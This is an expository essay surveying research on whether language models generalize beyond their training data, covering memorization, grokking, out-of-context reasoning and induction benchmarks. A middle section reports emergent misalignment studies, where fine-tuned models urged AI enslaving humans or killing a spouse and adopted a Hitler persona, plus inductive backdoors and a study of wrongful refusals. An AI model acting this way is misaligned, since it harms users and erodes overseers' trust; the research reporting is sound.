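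Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of copying. Researchers usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, long. Cooper criticizes another study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for reporting that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books after further training on other books. The study counted matches as short as five words and generated about a hundred times as much text as each book contains. In that much text, a phrase like "two cups on the table" can match a novel because it is ordinary English. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real.

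### Why a new string is weak evidence

A model trained on text stating that a bridge opened in 1931 can write that traffic first crossed it that year. The new sentence may share no long phrase with the corpus, but it contains no new information. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such paraphrases in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They converted passages into vectors that represent their meaning, searched the full training corpora of two small model families for the closest match to each output, and compared the similarity scores with those of new human text.

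When the models wrote without a prompt, their text was closer to the corpus than the human text was. When they continued a human document, text from the older family, SmolLM, was about as novel as human text, and text from SmolLM2 was slightly less novel. The method also detected reuse over longer stretches than n-gram counts had. Similar vectors do not prove that a model copied, since two writers can reach the same thought independently, but n-gram counts clearly overstate how much is new.

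Nonsense can also be new, so Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combined the share of unseen n-grams with a quality score from GPT-4o. When a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained to follow instructions wrote lines of poetry, about 71 percent of its 5-grams were new, compared with 36 percent for the human lines, and the quality was about the same. On practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects, its answers were nearly as original as the human ones (56 against 60 percent) but much worse, scoring 0.62 for quality against 0.91. Raising the temperature made a related model's text steadily more original, but beyond some point the loss in quality outweighed the gain in originality.

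A string that appears in the training text can still be the result of a new calculation, as with the digits of 2¹⁰⁰. Distinguishing inference from copying therefore requires a test in which the two would lead to different answers.

### Tasks altered so that recitation fails

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built such tests by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 = 100. A model that recites ordinary sums would answer 89. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when it wrote out its working.

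| Base | No examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the rarer base 9. This suggests that it depended on familiarity. In another test, it judged whether chess openings were legal. Its accuracy fell from 88 to 54 percent when the knights and bishops swapped places. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent.

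But recitation alone can't explain the score of 88.4 percent. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, and sixteen examples cover at most sixteen of them. GPT-4 must have had a procedure for addition that it could adjust. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together in different proportions. They acknowledge that some of the altered tasks may simply be harder than the originals.

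Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe similar drops elsewhere. GPT-4 did much worse on programming contest problems that weren't in its training data, and GPT-3's apparent success at reasoning about false beliefs faded when a researcher made small changes to the stories. They warn that a correct answer doesn't reveal how the model reached it, and that an error doesn't prove the model lacks the ability, just as a slip of the tongue doesn't prove that someone can't speak the language.

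These models date from 2023 or earlier, and it would be surprising if current ones still struggled with addition in base 9. Open problems in mathematics are now a stricter test, because nobody had written down the solutions. When Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, it could draw on known methods, but its training data contained no finished proof to copy.

### Tracing answers to documents

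Another approach is to identify which training documents made an answer more likely. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the two versions, but doing this millions of times would take far too much computation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) instead used influence functions, which estimate each document's effect from how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. It applied them to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million documents for each of 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model.

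The factual questions asked for things like the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved short sums, simple equations and slopes of lines. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

| Model | Factual questions with answer found | Reasoning questions with answer found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

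The answers to some reasoning steps appeared in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence. The influential documents often explained a method, such as finding the slope between two points by calculating (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included this procedure as code or mathematics. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different.

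This is good but inconclusive evidence that the models did not look up the answers. The sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues accept that rarer and more influential documents may lie outside it, though they find this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions, and they did not study harder forms of reasoning. Larger models may not work the same way on every problem, but the result shows that retrieval is not the only way a model can use its corpus.

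### Does written reasoning collapse on new problems?

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that these steps mostly reproduce patterns from training. They trained small models from scratch on two operations. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

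In one experiment, the models learned three of the four possible two-operation sequences but had never seen "move, then move". They got everything right on the familiar sequences. On the missing one, their written reasoning was always correct, but their final answer was almost always wrong, so they got the full chain right only 0.01 percent of the time.

The training data did not settle what the models should do. In every training example that began with a move, the second operation was a letter replacement, so the examples fit the rule "after a move, replace the letters" just as well as the rule "carry out the second instruction". As in the oatmeal problem, the data covered three cases and left a fourth open. The models seem to have learned the first rule, which was the wrong one. That rule would not fit training data with dozens of operations in varied combinations.

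In another experiment, the models were trained on only one order of the two different operations and tested on the other. Every final answer was right, but every chain was wrong. Both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so the models could write out the steps in the order they had learned and still finish correctly. Written steps are therefore not a reliable record of why an answer is right. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell likewise says that writing out the reasoning improves current reasoning models' results, but that the text may not reflect what happens inside them.

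Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. If no single error can cost more than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no cases in common. The theorem only sets an upper limit on the loss. For a combination that never occurred in training, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least 2B, which is above the maximum possible loss, B. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models will fail on new combinations, and the case for the "mirage" depends on the experiments.

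The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about large ones. Zhao and colleagues now partly answer this objection with similar results for models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and for two pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion weights that they trained further on the task. Goedecke's more persuasive objection is that the task only requires applying a fixed sequence of operations, which leaves nothing to choose, whereas a reasoning model can notice a mistake and try another approach. He also points out that the study doesn't compare the models with people, who reason badly outside their field too.

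One of Zhao and colleagues' own results is evidence against pure copying. Further training with a small share of examples of the missing combination, about 0.015 percent, quickly fixed the failure. These examples were too few to supply the answers for all the other strings, so the models must have generalized from them.

### Reinforcement learning and new skills

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training mostly helps a model find answers it could already produce. The paper compares open models before and after the training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but with a large enough k, often in the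 tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more.

Training can make a model much more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it has a 90 percent chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. On a single attempt at each problem, the base model solves about 2 and the trained model about 72. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model 80.

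It is hard to decide what a base model "could already produce", because it gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts it would eventually print any proof, but so would a program that typed at random. Comparisons with a base model are therefore informative only for numbers of attempts that someone could actually make. An answer that turns up once in a trillion tries is not within the model's range in any useful sense.

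Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested the question more directly by inventing functions that transform strings and giving them meaningless names, so that a model could not have learned them before. They first trained a model from the Llama family to apply each function on its own. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, and the model learned to handle new combinations, including combinations of more than two functions, which it had never been trained on. Ordinary next-token training on the same kind of problem did not produce this skill. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model could already perform that task's basic operations.

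The two results are compatible. Yue and colleagues studied reinforcement learning methods from early 2025 on standard tests, where the base models often had some chance of success. Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model specifically for combining skills. Their result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can only make a model more reliable at what it can already do, but it concerns a small artificial task and doesn't show how often the same thing happens in practice. Both studies used much weaker models than today's. AI has since solved open problems, which makes it hard to believe that the base model strictly limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, although these solutions don't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

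### When recombination is ampliative

Yuan and colleagues' functions also show why knowing that a model only recombines its data doesn't settle whether it goes beyond that data. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter. Then g turns "cat" into "ccat", and f turns that into "tacc". The two definitions entail the answer, so the inference is deductive even if nobody has combined f and g before. Working out a slope from the formula and two points is deductive too.

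Now suppose the model has no definition of f and has to learn it from examples. If the only example is that f turns "noon" into "noon", f might reverse strings or leave them unchanged. More examples would rule out some possibilities, but no finite list of examples entails what f does to every string. The model takes the ampliative step when it learns f, before it recombines f with anything else. Models that learned the slope procedure from worked examples may have taken such a step, whereas a document that states the formula gives the procedure directly.

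Other combinations are ampliative even when every piece is certain. Suppose one study establishes that a drug lowers blood pressure, and another that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. Someone may combine these findings to predict that the drug prevents strokes. The prediction could be false even if both findings are true, because the drug might also raise the risk of stroke in another way. "Ducks fly" and "otters fly" were also new combinations of this kind, but only "ducks fly" was true.

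Choosing which pieces to combine can be ampliative even when the finished combination is deductive, as when OpenAI's model applied number fields to Erdős's problem about distances.

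## Induction of rules the data do not state

The best evidence for the middle claim, that models have learned rules that hold beyond their corpus, comes from experiments in which researchers know all the training data, know that the rule is not stated in it, and can check the model's answers to new cases.

### Addition modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to do these sums, using the answers for 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The inputs represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 58 comes after 57.

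The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100 percent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

The sums the network had seen did not entail the others. More than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways of filling in the remaining answers are consistent with the training examples, and only one of them is addition modulo 113. A person who knew that the symbols stood for numbers and that the task was addition could deduce the missing answers, but the network didn't have those premises.

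The network is small enough that Nanda and colleagues could work out from its weights how it adds. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The network places each number on a circle. It represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, and does the same for b. Adding 113 to a number turns the angle through k full circles, so 150 and 37 land on the same point.
2. It combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

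   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). Turning forward by a and b and back by the right answer leads back to the starting point, where the cosine has its maximum of 1.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

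One frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4, while the right one totals 5.

To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the computation, and accuracy fell to chance. When they instead removed the other 95 percent, the network did slightly better. The network therefore gets its answers to the unseen sums from the rule, not from memorized sums. For this small domain, the middle claim is about as well established as a claim about a neural network can be.

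The experiment also shows that the network learned this rule because of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps pulling weights toward zero. The network first memorized its examples, then gradually built the circular method alongside the memorized answers. Finally, the penalty removed the memorized answers. Without some such penalty, the jump to correct answers did not occur in these experiments. Memorization and addition fit the data equally well, so the choice between them had to come from a bias in the learner. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same task.

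### Connecting the dots

Nobody can read the weights of a large language model in this much detail, so researchers test large models by asking them questions. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that is, trained the finished models further on a small set of new examples. In one task, the examples gave distances and compass directions between a place called "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometers to the distances. They then asked the model which city this was, and it answered Paris, which no training example had stated. The prompt contained no examples, and the model wrote out no reasoning. This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from training facts that aren't in the prompt.

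| Task | Hidden fact | What each training example showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Which real city each of five code names stands for | A distance or direction | GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time and gave the right local food, from five options, a probability of 57% |
| Coins | Whether a biased coin favors one side 70% or 80% of the time | One flip | All models preferred "80%", but the strength of the preference revealed the true bias in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
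| Functions | The formula behind each of 19 made-up function names | Usually one input and its output | GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5 |
| Mixture of functions | Which two of five unnamed functions were in use | Three inputs and their outputs | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six variables was even or odd | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |

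A model might answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous. To rule this out, the researchers usually measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different code name. In the functions task, a model that always names one of the 19 functions has a baseline of at most about 5 percent. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the model's score before fine-tuning. The models beat the baselines in all five tasks, though the margin was sometimes small, such as 6 percentage points when they had to apply one learned function to the output of another.

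When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities, because its earlier training made the more famous city much more likely. When asked to define x + 5, it often answered x + 2 or x + 3, so it had learned that the function adds a small number, but not which one. In the coin task, models came to assign a probability above 0.9 to an outcome whose true probability was 0.8. GPT-3.5 also couldn't distinguish biased coins from fair ones, though GPT-4 could.

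The tasks also differ in how ampliative they are, and the parity task isn't ampliative at all. Each of its examples is an equation, such as "X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 is odd", and thousands of these equations with only eight unknowns are enough to deduce every value. The coin task is ordinary induction from a sample. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that even an ideal reasoner would need at least 122 flips to tell a 70 percent coin from an 80 percent coin with 90 percent confidence. The functions task is also inductive, because a function can match x − 1 on every number the model saw and differ at 500. The city task lies in between. The distances narrow the place down to a small area, but they would fit a suburb of Paris nearly as well as Paris, and the model did have trouble telling Paris from small French towns.

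### A push toward a known concept

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers a less impressive explanation of these results. Wang and colleagues repeated the city and function tasks with Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, along with a task that trained the model to choose risky or safe options. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on had almost the same effect whatever the input, pushing the model's internal activity in one fixed direction even on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Researchers call such a fixed push a steering vector. When Wang and colleagues trained a single steering vector from scratch for each of these tasks, the model did at least as well as it had with LoRA.

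For the model trained to choose safe options, the push can be partly interpreted from the tokens it favored most, which included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already had concepts such as caution and Paris, each linked to many abilities. If so, fine-tuning only had to push the model toward one of these concepts, and a model pushed toward Paris could then answer questions about French food without having been trained on them.

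This is a plausible account of why the learning spreads so widely, but it leaves some details unexplained. The vectors that training found looked quite unlike the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the code name that stands for London. They also looked quite unlike one another when the researchers repeated the training.

The explanation doesn't make the inference less ampliative. Someone who works out from a list of distances that a place is Paris also relies on an existing concept of Paris. The inductive step is choosing that concept over all the others, and the distances do not guarantee the choice. The explanation does limit how new the conclusion can be, since the model picks from concepts it already has. GPT-3.5 also learned functions such as x + 883. It probably had no ready-made concept for that function, but it could build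 one from "add" and "883". The results are therefore good evidence for the middle claim but hardly any for the strong one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also tests whether models can use trained facts to explain new observations.

### Broad conclusions from narrow data

The city task had a right answer, but in other experiments the data fit several very different conclusions, and the models reached surprisingly broad ones.

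Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security hole. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told one user that AI should enslave humans, and suggested to another user, who was tired of their husband, that having him killed could be a fresh start. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were malicious, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The share was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

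In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The insecure code was identical, so the difference must come from what it implies about whoever wrote it. This suggests the model inferred that someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program without saying so is probably untrustworthy in other ways too.

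The same group reported stranger cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper. A model trained to use nineteenth-century bird names also acted in other conversations as if it were the nineteenth century, citing the telegraph as a recent invention. Another model was trained on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. None of the facts identified him by itself, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

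The bird names fit both "use old names for birds" and "it is the nineteenth century", and models differ in which rule they learn. GPT-4.1 learned the broader one, but *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that the effect was much weaker in one open model and not significant in another, Qwen3-8B. The training method also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained all the weights of the open model Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, whereas many earlier experiments had used LoRA, and only about 0 to 1 percent of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. Adding a penalty on large changes, in case training every weight had changed the model too much, did not bring the effect back. The model also scored low on writing insecure code, at 9.9 percent even without the penalty, so its results are only loosely comparable with GPT-4o's.

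Most later explanations of emergent misalignment resemble the one that Wang and colleagues gave for the city task. Betley and colleagues cite several studies that found directions in a model's activity corresponding to a "persona". In one, training on insecure code strengthened a feature associated with toxic characters, which then became active in unrelated conversations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds that a lesson learned under one set of instructions spreads further if the persona those instructions produce is close to the model's default persona. Bringing the two personas closer together made later lessons spread more widely. But emergent misalignment doesn't depend on the training that gives a chat model its helpful character, because base models show it too.

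These experiments are striking evidence for the weak claim, since nothing in a set of insecure programs entails that AI should rule the world. They are weaker evidence for the middle claim, because the training data don't determine how the model should behave elsewhere. For example, nobody can say whether a model trained on old bird names is right to talk about the telegraph. The model's conclusion is often a reasonable guess about who would write such text, but it is wrong as a guess about what the trainer wanted.

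Ordinary training produces smaller errors of the same type. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched for prompts that lead well-known models to use a trained behavior where it doesn't belong. Of the prompts it found for wrongful refusals, GPT-5.1 failed on all and Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 1 percent. The search was designed to find failures, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users meet them. Slightly rewording the prompts seldom removed the failures, which suggests that the models had learned a rule with the wrong boundaries.

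### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The simplest mechanism known to contribute to it is the induction head, which Millière and Buckner describe as a circuit in a two-layer transformer. One attention head gives each token information about the token before it. A second head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in a text, the circuit makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr".

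When a model predicts that the name that followed "Mr" earlier in the prompt will probably follow it again, it is using a simple form of enumerative induction. The prediction can be wrong, because the next "Mr" may refer to someone else. The model applies a method stored in its weights to evidence in the prompt.

Models can also draw more abstract conclusions from a prompt. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless facts from Hitler's biography into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B as questions and answers. After 5 to 10 facts, the model identified itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The chance that it would identify as Hitler reached 50% at around six facts.

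The change followed an S-shaped curve, as it would if the model were updating a probability with each fact. Suppose the odds of the persona start at 1 to 729 and every fact triples them. The probability is then 10 percent after four facts, 50 percent after six and 90 percent after eight, so it rises sharply even though every fact counts equally. This doesn't prove that the model computes odds, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

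Models sometimes infer hidden facts better from fine-tuning than from examples in a prompt. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model did worse on all five tasks, and no better than the baselines on cities, coins and parity. Letting it reason in writing would probably have helped, but they did not do so. The result still suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the hidden facts during training, because a model that can't infer the city from 200 distances in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling them when asked.

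### Where induction fails

Wenyue Hua and colleagues tested this kind of learning more strictly in *InductionBench* (2025). A model sees pairs of strings and has to state the rules that turn the first string into the second. The rules come from some of the simplest classes that computer scientists have defined. In one class, what happens to a letter depends only on that letter and a few letters before it. For example, a rule might change every "a" right after a "b" into a "b". The pairs are enough to identify the rules for someone who knows their class. Even the best models available in early 2025 often failed, especially when the rules depended on more of the preceding letters or when there were more rules.

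Because the class is given as a premise, finding the rule is closer to solving a puzzle than to open-ended induction. The failures therefore reflect worse on the models, but they are less relevant to induction without such a premise. The models are also nearly two years old.

*ABD* (2026) gave somewhat newer models several small artificial worlds and asked for one logical formula that picks out the exceptions to a default rule. The researchers then checked the formula on new worlds. Depending on the version of the task, Claude Opus 4.6's formulas worked in the given worlds 98 to 100 percent of the time but in the new worlds only 49 to 87 percent. For GPT-5.2, the ranges were 85 to 100 percent in the given worlds and 54 to 68 percent in the new ones.

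Models sometimes fail to apply rules they seem to have already. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) used simple puzzles such as "Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is three, because Alice is one of them. Scores varied widely between versions with the same structure and difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better, but their scores still fluctuated. Such changes would not affect someone who had learned the rule "add one for Alice".

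Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in the 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting the next positions of planets in new systems. Newtonian mechanics explains these paths by a force that grows with the masses and shrinks with the square of the distance. To test whether the transformer had learned an equivalent rule, the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. The formula made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. General-purpose language models from that year also failed to recover the law when the researchers gave them force data in a prompt.

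The transformer's predictions were right for planets it had never seen, so it satisfies the middle claim for orbits. But its rules were narrower than Newton's, which isn't surprising, because a planet's last few positions are nearly enough to predict its next one. Training therefore did little to make the transformer represent forces or masses. Kepler also described the planets' paths correctly without a law of force. For addition modulo 113, no shortcut would have worked on the unseen sums, and the penalty on large weights favored a general method over memorizing. Accurate predictions are evidence that a model has learned some rule that works, but weak evidence that it is the rule a scientist would write down.

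### Training on three kinds of reasoning

Models that are weak at induction might improve with practice. Cao, Tan and colleagues (*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, 2026) trained two models, each with 8 billion weights, separately on deduction, induction and abduction. The deduction task was to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. The induction task was to continue number sequences such as 2, 5, 10, 13, 26, where the pattern "add 3, then double" gives 29 as the next number. The abduction task was to work backward from a goal to the assumptions that would make it true. Two larger models supplied worked solutions for the training.

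Training on deduction transferred best to the other kinds of reasoning. Across 16 combinations of model, teacher and training method, it improved induction in nine and abduction in nine. Training on abduction improved deduction in only four and induction in five. The table shows the best average accuracy on realistic problems in ordinary language, such as detective puzzles and checking claims from Wikipedia.

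| Trained on | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 70.1% | 58.7% |
| Induction | 69.5% | 57.6% |
| Abduction | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| All three | 69.0% | 56.1% |

Cao and colleagues call deduction a "universal donor", which seems too strong for differences of at most three points. One of the teachers that wrote the worked solutions, Llama 3.3 70B, solved only 16 percent of the abduction tasks, and the researchers did not remove its wrong solutions. The students may have gained little from abduction partly because they were trained on bad examples of it. Bad examples can't be the whole explanation, because the same teacher solved more of the induction tasks (55 percent) than the deduction tasks (33 percent), yet training on deduction still helped more.

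### A preference for simplicity

The usual explanation for how models find good rules is that they are biased toward simple ones, and there is some direct evidence of this bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues gave networks random weights and looked at which function each one computed before any training. A network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output can compute any of 2¹²⁸ functions, most of which have no pattern. The random networks computed simple functions far more often than they would have if all functions were equally likely.

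Those networks were not transformers, but in 2023 Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found a similar bias toward simple functions in transformers. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, or how often changing one input changes the output. Transformers with random weights tended to compute functions of low sensitivity, more so than recurrent networks, an older type that reads its input one step at a time. Other biases come from the transformer's design, which uses the same weights at every position and makes it easy to copy from anywhere in the text.

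Simple rules also seem to hold up better once a model has found them. On problems in *ABD* where several models had written formulas that fit the given worlds, the formulas no longer than the reference solution held in new worlds 85 percent of the time. Longer formulas held 28 percent of the time, and often failed because they dealt with the examples case by case. But very short formulas also tended to do badly, because they left out distinctions that mattered.

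Some researchers compare this preference with an ideal method of induction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The ideal predictor considers every process that a computer program could carry out to generate the data. It gives each process a starting weight, larger for shorter programs, and predicts with the weighted average of them all. As data come in, it shifts weight toward the processes that have predicted well. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the guarantee behind the idea. If a process starts with weight v, then on any sequence, however long, the average loses at most this much more than the process itself:

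log₂(1/v) bits

The predictor's total loss is therefore at most 20 bits more than that of a process with a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰, however long the sequence. Apart from the choice of units, this loss is the cross-entropy that language models minimize, which is one reason the comparison is attractive.

The guarantee applies only if some program can predict the data, so it doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch results. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1963 that no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing a next digit that the predictor considers no more than 50 percent likely. The sequence follows an exact rule, so another program could predict it perfectly, but this predictor never does better than a coin toss. Solomonoff's ideal predictor escapes this problem only because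 no computer can run it, and computers can at best approximate it. Sterkenburg concludes that the attempt to find a universal predictor fails, and questions whether it gives Occam's razor a foundation or machine learning an ideal to aim for.

Every transformer is a program, so Putnam's argument applies to all of them. This hardly matters in practice, because nobody will accidentally come across a sequence designed to defeat a particular model. Transformers differ from the ideal predictor in ways that matter more. A transformer has a fixed amount of computation for each token, and it keeps only one setting of its weights, whereas the ideal predictor keeps every hypothesis. The ideal predictor also treats rules with short programs as simple, but some of these rules are hard for a transformer to learn. For example, a short program can tell whether a string of a thousand binary digits contains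 an odd number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, and transformers have great difficulty learning such rules from examples alone. Newton's law of gravity can also be written as a short program, and the transformer trained on planets did not learn it.

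## Abduction, and predictions tested against the world

A transformer can predict where a planet will go next without any explanation of why it moves. The strong claim requires a model to produce new explanations or concepts that prove correct. Evidence for that claim must include a hypothesis from a model and an observation that could have contradicted the hypothesis.

### Generating a hypothesis and choosing one

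Suppose someone finds the lawn wet in the morning. It may have rained, or the sprinkler may have come on. Thinking of these explanations and choosing between them are separate tasks.

Probabilities can help with the choice. Suppose that rain had a 20 percent chance last night, the sprinkler had a 5 percent chance of running, and either would certainly have wet the lawn. Rain is then four times as probable. But the street is dry, which has a probability of 2 percent after rain and 90 percent after a night of sprinkling. Multiplying the figures gives

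rain : sprinkler = 0.20 × 0.02 : 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.004 : 0.045

The sprinkler is now about eleven times as probable as rain. But if the real cause was a burst pipe and nobody thought of it, no calculation of this kind will find it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to inferring the best explanation because the best one anybody has thought of may be the best of a bad lot.

Peirce described abduction sometimes as forming a hypothesis and sometimes as choosing one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the confusion in research on language models to this ambiguity. Most scholars think Peirce mainly meant forming hypotheses. Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, was mainly concerned with choosing between them, and Peter Lipton later combined the two into a two-stage process.

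Salimi and colleagues tested eleven models on both stages. In a medical task, the models either ranked a given list of diagnoses or came up with their own. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was among a model's top three.

| Model | Ranking a given list | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.0% | 32.0% |

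Part of the gap comes from the format, since even a random ranking of a short list often puts the right diagnosis in the top three. But the gap is large enough to suggest that thinking of a hypothesis is harder than choosing one from a list. Models also struggled with longer stories, even when given a list of answers. The best model solved 43 percent of a set of detective mysteries, while the average person solved 47 percent and the best human solvers over 80 percent.

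Abduction is hard to mark fairly because several hypotheses may explain the same facts. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6 percent on one test of supplying a missing fact and 21.5 percent on another. Salimi and colleagues suspect the second score is low partly because more than one answer would often have worked. They also pooled results from three earlier studies, in which the median accuracy was 80 percent for deduction, 42.5 percent for abduction and 28.8 percent for induction. Those figures mix different models and tasks, so they are a poor guide to which form of inference is hardest for models.

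A hypothesis can follow from the evidence without explaining it. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize this, using a version of Peirce's bag. If everything in the bag was white, then having been in the bag would explain why some balls are white. If instead everything white was in the bag, we can deduce that the white balls were in the bag, but this doesn't explain their color. In cases like the second, the right answer was that none of the hypotheses offered was a good explanation. Without worked examples, GPT-4 chose the right hypothesis in over 80 percent of the cases that had one, but it got all 108 of the other cases wrong. With eight examples, Llama 3 70B got 63 percent of the cases without a good hypothesis right. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are mostly of historical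 interest.

### Naming a chatbot from its replies

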